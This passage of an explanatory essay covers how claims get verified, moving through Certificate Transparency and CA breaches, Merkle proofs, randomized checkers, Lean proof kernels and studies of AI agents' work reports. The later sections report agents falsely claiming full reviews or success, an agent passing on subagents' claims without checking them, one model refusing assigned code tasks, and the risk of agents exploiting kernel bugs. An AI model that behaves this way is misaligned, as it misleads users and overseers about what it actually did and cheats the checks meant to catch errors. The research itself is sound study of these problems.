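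The authority is supposed to check that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking them to put a code on the site. The browser checks only the authority's signature. Browsers carry a list of trusted authorities, and for many years they accepted a certificate for any domain from any authority on the list, so an attacker had to deceive or break into only one authority.

A domain's owner can easily recognise a false certificate because they know which ones they requested. But attackers show a false certificate only to their victims, so before public logs the owner had little chance of seeing it.

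### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its network, and on July 10 began issuing false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report to the Dutch government, identified 531 of them and warned that the list was incomplete. DigiNotar discovered the breach on July 19 but kept it secret. It revoked the false certificates it knew about but missed one that covered Google's sites.

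Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The figure is based on the 298,140 network addresses that sent DigiNotar requests to check whether the certificate was still valid, and it is approximate because several people can share an address.

The DigiNotar breach became public in late August, after a user in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, received a browser warning and posted it on a forum, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of valid keys for Google's sites, a protection that few other domains had. DigiNotar went bankrupt soon afterward.

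DigiNotar's records could not show how many false certificates existed. The company kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators, Hoogstraaten and colleagues, found signs of tampering. They concluded that a lack of suspicious entries could not rule out misuse. They also found serial numbers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's official records.

### Certificate Transparency, step by step

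The breach helped to prompt Certificate Transparency, a system that puts certificates in transparency logs, which are public lists that operators may add to but not alter. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, describe version 2 of the design, although the logs that Chrome accepts follow either the 2013 version or a newer variant of it. A certificate normally goes through these steps:

1. The authority writes a precertificate, a signed draft of the certificate, and submits it to several logs.
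2. Each log checks that the draft comes from an authority it recognises, which keeps out junk. It does not check who owns the domain.
3. The log returns a signed timestamp. This is the operator's promise to add the entry within a set time, traditionally 24 hours.
4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
5. The browser checks the timestamps when it connects to the site. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days, and three if it lasts longer. At least two must come from different operators.
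6. Domain owners, or monitoring services that they use, read the new entries and look for certificates that nobody requested.

An intruder at an authority can still log a false certificate for google.com and collect the timestamps, and browsers will accept it. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance". But the intruder has to publish the certificate where Google can find it. Google can then ask the authority to revoke it and browser makers to block it.

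In the Claimant Model's terms, the browser believes the claim before the domain owner verifies it. Users remain at risk until the owner checks the log and somebody acts on what the owner finds.

### The hash tree

A dishonest operator could promise to add a certificate and then leave it out, or delete it later. Few people can check for this by keeping their own copies. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* counts 127.4 billion entries across current and archived logs. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets anyone check a log with very little data. This one holds seven certificates, numbered 0 to 6:

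```
                    root
                /           \
           k                     l
        /     \                /   \
     g           h           i      \
    / \         / \         / \      \
  a     b     c     d     e     f     j
  |     |     |     |     |     |     |
  0     1     2     3     4     5     6
```

Each letter is a hash. The bottom row contains the hashes of the certificates, and each hash above it is computed from two below, so g = H(a ‖ b). Certificate 6 has no neighbour yet, so its hash joins the tree one level higher. The real design also adds a different prefix to each kind of input, so nobody can pass off a joined pair as a certificate. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

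To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies c, g and l. Anyone who has the certificate can compute d from it and then work upwards:

**h = H(c ‖ d), k = H(g ‖ h), root = H(k ‖ l)**

If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the tree. To fake the proof for a missing certificate, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The difficulty of doing this also protects a TPM's registers.

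Each level doubles the number of certificates a tree can hold, so an inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for a single tree with all 127.4 billion entries would need only 37 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without changing its earlier entries. Suppose a monitor saved the root, k, when the log had four certificates. Now that the log has seven, the operator sends l, the hash of the new tree's right half, and the monitor checks that H(k ‖ l) equals the new root. If the operator had deleted certificate 2 in the meantime, the left half would no longer hash to k and the check would fail.

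The proof is longer if the old tree ended partway through a branch. For growth from three certificates to seven, the proof consists of the hashes c, d, g and l. The monitor first checks that H(g ‖ c) equals the old root, then combines g and c with d and l to compute the new root. A consistency proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 31 for a billion entries. The verifier of a TPM's event log has to replay the whole list instead.

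### Split views and witnesses

These proofs cannot reveal that an operator is keeping two trees. Suppose the operator shows victims' browsers a tree containing a false certificate for google.com, and shows Google a tree without it. Both trees grow correctly, so every proof succeeds. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that users of their protocol have to treat each log as a trusted third party because of such split views.

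Two people could expose the fraud by comparing what they had received, since two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove misconduct. Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent server that stores the last state it signed for each log. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* tells the witness what to do when a log submits a new state. The witness checks the log's signature, compares the stated starting point with its own record and verifies the consistency proof. It then saves the new state and returns a timestamped signature.

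The witness has to compare the log's new state with the one it has on record and save the new state in one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise, two overlapping requests could leave it with the older state on record, which is another example of the gap between time of check and time of use.

A browser or other program can then require signatures from several witnesses. Suppose it trusts ten and requires six. Two conflicting views would need twelve signatures in total, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness will not do. Requiring five would be unsafe, because each view could collect five honest signatures. In general, if a program trusts *n* witnesses and requires *q* signatures, a split view needs at least 2*q* − *n* dishonest witnesses.

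A single witness's signature is weaker evidence. According to a 2022 discussion at Sigsum, a project that builds transparency logs, it means only that the witness has not seen a split view from the log. A witness's first signature is weaker still, because the witness has no earlier state to compare. An operator might also hide recent entries by continuing to show domain owners an old state that witnesses signed. The witness protocol does not solve this problem.

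Chrome does not require witness signatures for certificates. Until 2022 it required a timestamp from one of Google's own logs, so Google had a copy of every certificate Chrome accepted. O'Brien (2022) announced in *Chrome CT Policy Update* that Chrome would instead require timestamps from two separate log operators. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* notes that an authority and two operators could, in theory, collude to produce a certificate that has valid timestamps but never appears in public. An authority that ran one of the logs itself would need to collude with only one other operator.

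Google tries to catch such behaviour by testing the logs itself. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a monitor that checks whether certificates appear in the logs and whether the trees are consistent. According to transparency.dev, as of April 2026 Google was also running test witnesses and still preparing one for regular service.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Public logs expose a false certificate only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which uses that address for a service that looks up the network addresses of websites. An attacker who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept traffic from devices that trusted Fina, could have impersonated the service to those devices.

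Fina put the certificates in the public logs, where they went unnoticed for about 18 months. Fina revoked some within minutes but left one from May 2025 unrevoked for more than three months.

A post about the certificates appeared on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's bug-reporting programme, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare began to investigate on September 3, after Zhang (2025) publicly reported in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid.

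Cloudflare runs a log and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare wrote of its own monitoring, "We failed three times." Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and the alerts it did send were not filtered well enough for staff to keep up with them. Because there were so many alerts, Cloudflare had also left them switched off for some of its domains.

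Cloudflare said the discovery was also lucky because most programs that look up addresses do not require timestamps, so Fina's certificates could have worked in them without appearing in a log. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's list of authorities included it.

Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates for internal testing, mistyped the addresses and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare wrote in its account that it had "no way to verify this". It found no evidence of an attack but acknowledged that it would not be able to see interception close to a user.

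### Two incidents in October 2026

Chrome's security team used the logs to respond after attackers hijacked domains under .gh, .sl and .as, the country codes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. Someone who controls a domain's records can pass a certificate authority's usual check, so the authority can follow its rules and still issue a false certificate. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that an examination of the logs identified 32 unauthorised certificates. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how the team also found and blocked certificates for other affected organisations. Google still urged domain owners to monitor the logs for all their domains.

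The second incident involved eMudhra, a certificate authority that generated eight private keys so badly that anyone could work them out from its public certificates. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, found that one of them was the number 4. The flaw lasted from April 2025 until researchers reported it in October 2026, and any of the keys would have let an attacker impersonate any website.

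The logs contained no certificates signed with those keys during that period. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), this indicates that nobody could have attacked browsers that enforce logging, such as Chrome, Firefox and Safari. The absence of entries is strong evidence because eMudhra did not control the logs and these browsers reject certificates without log timestamps. At DigiNotar, the intruder controlled the logs, so missing entries proved nothing. The conclusion about eMudhra assumes that log operators did not issue timestamps for certificates they then hid, and it does not cover the many other programs that do not require logging.

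### Log design and browser policy in 2026

Operators have been replacing the original logs, which are expensive to run and sometimes add entries late. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt was spending nearly a million dollars a year on cloud services for its logs. Several important logs had also missed the 24-hour deadline for adding entries. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its original logs on February 28, 2026.

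The newer "static" logs store the tree as ordinary files, each containing up to 256 hashes or certificates. Copies of these files are cheap to distribute, so monitors can download a whole log more easily. Let's Encrypt's version adds a certificate to the tree before it returns the timestamp, so there is no delay between the promise to log a certificate and its entry. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) explains that Chrome allows other static logs a delay of up to one minute. As a precaution, Chrome initially required at least one timestamp from a log of the original type, but it no longer does.

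More software now requires timestamps. Firefox began requiring them on desktop computers with version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and on Android with version 145. However, Chrome stops requiring timestamps if its list of logs has not been updated for 70 days, so that an old copy does not reject certificates from logs missing from its list.

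Since June 15, 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required every authority that Chrome trusts to log each precertificate before issuing the corresponding certificate. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, said it would log even its test certificates from June 1. Google's rule helps users of programs that don't check timestamps, as long as the authority obeys it. It would not have applied to Fina, which Chrome does not trust.

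Google plans to make logging part of issuing a certificate. Under the design in Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), an authority signs the root of a tree that may hold millions of certificates, and each website sends browsers a proof that its entry is in the tree. A certificate could not exist outside a public tree. The design also saves data, because quantum-resistant signatures are large and one would cover the whole tree. Google is testing it with Cloudflare and plans the first public trees for early 2027.

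The authority could still put a false claim in the tree. Google is therefore also exploring a requirement that authorities publish lasting proof each time they check that an applicant controls a domain. People other than the domain's owner could then verify that proof.

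## Claims that come with a checkable proof

Lasting proof of domain checks is still only a proposal, but some other claims already come with proof that anyone can verify. For example, someone who claims that 8,051 is not prime can add that it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two factors. The claimant's honesty doesn't matter, because a prime number has no such factors.

In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn calls a program "certifying" if it returns a witness, such as the two factors, along with its answer. If the answer is wrong, no witness should pass the check. A good witness can make a difficult check easy. You can confirm that a list of names is in alphabetical order by reading it once, but Mehlhorn notes that it is harder to check that a sorting program hasn't changed the names. If the program also returns each name's position in the original list, the checker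 can look up each name there and tick off its position, and a missing name will leave a position unticked.

In these cases the claimant can safely supply all the evidence, because the checker can test it completely. The airline's agent cannot supply such evidence for "I have refunded your card", because whether the money moved depends on the state of the payment company's computers.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

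Some answers need no witness. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a rented server multiplies A by B and returns C:

**A = [[1,2],[3,4]], B = [[5,6],[7,8]], C = [[19,22],[43,51]]**

The last entry is wrong, since the correct value is 50. To check the answer without repeating the multiplication, the customer tosses a coin for each entry of a column of numbers, *r*, so that each entry is 0 or 1. The customer then compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. For a correct product these are always equal. For this false one, the four possible choices of *r* give:

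| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (5,7) | (19,43) | (19,43) | Pass |
| (0,1) | (6,8) | (22,50) | (22,51) | Fail |
| (1,1) | (11,15) | (41,93) | (41,94) | Fail |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | Pass |

Half of the choices expose the error, and for matrices of any size at least half always will. Let D = AB − C, so that the check passes only if every entry of D*r* is zero. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of D*r* is then

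***d* × *rⱼ* + terms that do not depend on *rⱼ***

Whatever the other coin tosses gave, changing *rⱼ* from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *d*, so the sum cannot be zero for both values. A wrong answer therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and *k* rounds, each with new coin tosses, with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that a wrong answer passes twenty rounds is less than one in a million, so by the odds formula, passing all twenty multiplies the odds that the answer is right by more than a million. A single failure proves that the answer is wrong, because a correct answer never fails.

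The check also takes less computation than multiplying the matrices again. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the check take about 60 million.

The server has to commit to its answer before it learns *r*. If it knows that *r* will be (1,0), it can put anything in the second column of C, because the check multiplies that column by zero. If the matrices have more than 20 columns, a server that knows the choices for twenty rounds in advance can always find a false answer that passes them all. For much the same reason, verifiers in remote attestation choose a new nonce for each request, and people who test AI agents hide the answers. The customer should also limit the number of attempts, since a one-in-a-million chance becomes likely after a few million tries.

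### Program checkers

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this kind of test. Their program checker receives a program, an input and the program's answer, and it may also run the program on other inputs. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, give an informal definition in two parts, which a more exact version states as follows:

- If the program is correct on every input, the checker very probably outputs "correct".
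- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker very probably outputs "incorrect".

If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict.

Blum and Kannan required the checker to be asymptotically faster than any program for the problem. As inputs grow, the checker's own running time, excluding its calls to the program, must become a vanishing fraction of the time needed to solve the problem. The checker therefore can't solve the problem again and compare answers, so it must do something different. They ruled out solving it again, even though a correct second program would meet both conditions, because a programmer who had one would not need the first, and two programs that work in the same way may share a mistake. The rule doesn't help a programmer who misunderstood the problem, because both the program and its checker may then be for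 the wrong problem.

Freivalds' check takes time proportional to *n*² for matrices with *n* rows and columns. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a new result by an OpenAI model that reduces the time for multiplication to roughly *n*^2.25, which is still slower than the check.

A checker can sometimes test an answer that has no obvious proof by questioning the program that gave it. Suppose a program reports that two networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the structures differ, a correct program will always answer "yes" when the checker picked the first and "no" when it picked the second. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no trace of which network the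 checker picked, so the program can only guess and will be wrong half the time on average. If the checker repeats the test 20 times, a false claim has less than one chance in a million of passing every time.

Mehlhorn argues that checkers are simple programs and usually need simpler mathematics than the programs they check, so they are much easier to prove correct. This suits the Air Force panel's requirement that the trusted mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

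### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula described how someone could safely run a program from a stranger if the program came with a proof. The hospital could use his method, proof-carrying code, for its records program:

1. The hospital writes a safety policy, for instance that the program may read and write only its own area of memory.
2. The supplier writes the program and a formal proof that it follows the policy.
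3. The hospital's computer goes through the program's machine instructions and derives a logical formula. For every instruction that writes to memory, the formula requires the address to lie within the permitted area.
4. A small checker on the hospital's computer tests whether the supplier's proof establishes that formula.

The supplier does the work of finding the proof, which may be hard. The hospital derives the formula from the file it received, so the supplier cannot substitute a proof about some other program. If an attacker alters the file on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still follows the policy. The hospital therefore needs no signature and doesn't have to trust the supplier's compiler.

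A system that receives a program with a proof must still trust the proof checker and the software that derives the formula to be proved, and it must choose the right policy. For example, a program proven to stay within its own memory can still show a doctor the wrong patient's allergies.

### How Lean checks a mathematical proof

Mathematicians use proof assistants, which are programs for writing statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Much of the mathematics that AI models produced in 2026 uses a proof assistant called Lean. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes Lean as built around the kernel, a small trusted component that has to check every proof.

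Programming languages give each piece of data a type, such as "number" or "text". In Lean, a proof is also a piece of data, and its type is the statement it proves. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When a longer proof applies this function to an input, the kernel works out the input's type and checks that it is P. If it is, the result is a proof of Q. The kernel works through the whole proof this way and accepts it only if the final type matches the theorem's statement.

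People and AI models rarely write proofs in this much detail. They write shorter commands, and a larger part of Lean called the elaborator expands them into a full proof. Nobody has to trust the elaborator, since the kernel should reject any faulty proof the elaborator produces.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code and the libraries it imports. A prover can therefore cheat by adding an axiom. Lean also treats "sorry", a placeholder for steps not yet proved, as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. Lean has three standard axioms, and a reader should ask about any others.

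The reference treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. Compiling a Lean project can run arbitrary code from it, so a malicious proof could take over the computer that checks it. For unreviewed AI-generated proofs, the reference recommends a tool called comparator. Someone other than the prover writes the statement to be proved in a separate file, the "challenge". Comparator compiles the prover's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, the kernel checks this data, and comparator confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the challenge.

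### What remains to be trusted

The user still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sandbox and whoever wrote the challenge. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the kernel wrongly accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel never checked one expression in the proof because an internal translation dropped it. Another user reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of that report.

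The elaborator would have caught the bad expression, but the proof bypassed it and went straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting the features that allowed this, but De Moura, Lean's chief architect, rejected the idea because an attacker can also write the compiled files directly. An online shop that relies on checks run in the customer's browser has the same problem.

The false proof also passed nanoda, a second kernel written by another programmer in a different language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug that its developer had fixed a week earlier, but Kumar's project had passed the old version. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He works on Isabelle, a rival proof assistant, and thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. He prefers an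 older design in which a small set of built-in rules is the only way to create a theorem, so the system doesn't have to store whole proofs.

Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence on the other side. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI model to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two kernels' mistakes often differ. But the mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second kernel would catch a false proof in ordinary use. Stored proofs also let people who distrust Lean's kernel use another one.

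Lean's developers have since added kernels that come with proofs of their own. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche that would let it accept a false theorem. But the proof depends on set theory being consistent and on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. The compiler that built con-leche could also have a bug. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a separate compiler, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. As with diverse double-compiling, a compiler bug would have to affect both versions to go unnoticed.

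An AI agent might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug than to write a difficult proof. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The example leaves out "positive" and uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

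Lean compiles this false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It would reject any attempted proof of it but accept a proof of its negation, which a careless or dishonest author could present as proof that Fermat was wrong. A misstatement can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If the statement covered only values of *n* that were both above and below 3, Lean would accept a trivial proof because no such values exist.

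Someone other than the prover should confirm the statement, since a prover who misread the problem once will probably misread it again.

Reading a statement can take a lot of work. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains definitions that human experts have carefully reviewed, but it lacks many that advanced problems need. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a wrong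 entry in the list would often make the theorem false and impossible to prove, but the evidence still comes from the prover.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript, as well as a construction used in the other two.

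About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to Xena, the three withdrawn ones did not. So the withdrawals aren't evidence against Lean. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error, because the kernel rejects a step that doesn't follow.

The three withdrawals are also weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable. All three came from one error, and a random error would have about a 55% chance of falling in a manuscript without code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, and calls this normal for new mathematics. The better reason to trust a formal proof is how the kernel works.

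Even then, the code has to prove the right theorem. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that never states the paper's main result, according to Xena. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proves the main result, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" might assume that it does.

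Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not tested this systematically, although he had no reason to expect failures. Some statements are much easier to confirm than others. For example, the formal statement of one major result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

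Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, also point out that when an AI model translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The Lean proof is then not reliable evidence that the written one is correct. They give OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as an example where the formal and written proofs don't correspond.

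They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This applies only to a method that works on all texts, so an expert may still be able to confirm one particular statement. If that statement is right, a valid Lean proof establishes the theorem even when the written argument is faulty. A reader who wants to rely on the written argument or reuse a step from it still has to check it separately.

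### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about the zeta function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He made it with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how other people confirmed it within a day:

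- They took the statement from Mathlib, where experts had already reviewed it, instead of from Alpöge's code.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, checked the exported proof, which was plain data that could not run malicious code.

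Alpöge supplied all 17 million lines of evidence, but he did not control the statement, the checkers or the computers they ran on. Checking a proof on an independent computer can require expensive hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier formal proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, its 13 million lines exhausted his computer's memory. He could compile them only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores, so the claimant provided the computer that ran the check. De Moura warns that the current way of using outside kernels will not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

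A successful check also doesn't explain a proof. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but they still have to work out why. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

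## How accurately AI agents report their own work

Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck Alpöge's proof. An AI agent that reports having read every file in a folder seldom provides anything comparable to check, so a reader who doubts the report has to repeat the work or consult a record of what the agent did.

The harness, which is the software that runs an agent, usually writes that record. It passes the model's requests, such as opening a file, to the computer and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples.

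An agent overclaims when it reports work or completion that the evidence contradicts. One kind of overclaim is what Advani called a false success, as with the airline agent's missing refund. An agent can also overclaim when the task succeeds, for example by fixing a bug but falsely reporting that it ran tests.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents accurately report how much they have read. In each of its five tasks, an agent must write a short report on a large set of files. The two document tasks are planning a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The three code tasks are a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, and a decision on whether a payments program is ready for release.

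The researchers ran twelve models twenty times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' harnesses, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The researchers asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review and did not press it to claim more than it had done. All the files were available and all the tools worked.

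To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines unique to each file. They counted a file as opened if at least one of these lines appeared in the result of a tool call made by the agent or by a subagent (a helper the agent had started). Seeing the file's name in a list was not enough. The test is lenient because one of these lines is enough to pass it, even for a long file.

For each run that left a file unopened, an AI model compared the agent's report with the list of opened and unopened files. It decided whether the report falsely claimed a full review, didn't mention the unopened files, or disclosed them. The researchers had the model judge each of these runs eight times, and all eight answers matched for 91.1% of the runs. This shows that the judge was consistent, but it could still have made the same mistake each time.

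Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). At the end of those runs, they falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of cases and didn't mention the unopened files in another 27.5%, so they misled the user in 80.4%. The table gives rounded percentages for each model.

| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete runs: false claim | Incomplete runs: gap unmentioned | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
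|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 59 | 0 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 74 | 2 | 25 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 10 | 66 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 34 | 56 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 52 | 13 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 58 | 8 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 63 | 22 | 15 |
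| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 74 | 9 | 18 |

The share of incomplete runs in which the model misled the user ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models also misled users in different ways. Opus 5 either admitted that work was unfinished or made a false claim, while Grok-4.6 usually did not mention the unfinished work.

On these tasks, an agent's claim of a full review was more likely to be false than true. Agents made 409 false claims of this kind and opened every file in only 366 runs, so at most 366 such claims could have been true.

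In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them "in full". GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program. This was true, but a reader would naturally assume that it had opened every module, and it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 said in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called a large group of unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

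These rates do not carry over to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Missed defects and the effect of delegation

The researchers planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents missed 32.4% of the defects in runs where they opened every file, 42.0% where they skipped files without mentioning it, and 58.2% where they falsely claimed a full review.

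Agents missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted the gap. Many of these runs were reviews of the mathematical proofs, whose defects were harder to spot. Readers of these reviews at least knew that something might be missing. Across all runs, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

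One remedy is to divide the reading among subagents. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600. Requiring them raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195.

Agents that had to delegate left far fewer reviews incomplete, so they produced fewer misleading reports in total, about 183 compared with about 276 for agents that could not delegate. But when their reviews were incomplete, they misled the user more often, in 93.8% of cases compared with 80.7%.

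When the main agent delegates work, it also relies on what its subagents report, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on their claims without verifying them. Some of the remaining incomplete reviews may have misled the user for this reason, but the experiment did not test this.

### Reports to working developers

OverclaimBench uses artificial tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) examines real conversations between developers and coding agents. The paper defines an unfaithful report as one that makes a false claim about the agent's work or a claim that goes beyond what the records support. This standard is broader than OverclaimBench's.

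The researchers drew two samples, the first to find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make. This sample contained only cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. The researchers sorted 339 such claims into four categories and eleven subtypes. A few claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
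| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent said a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without evidence that singled it out |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" because of a health check on the old one |

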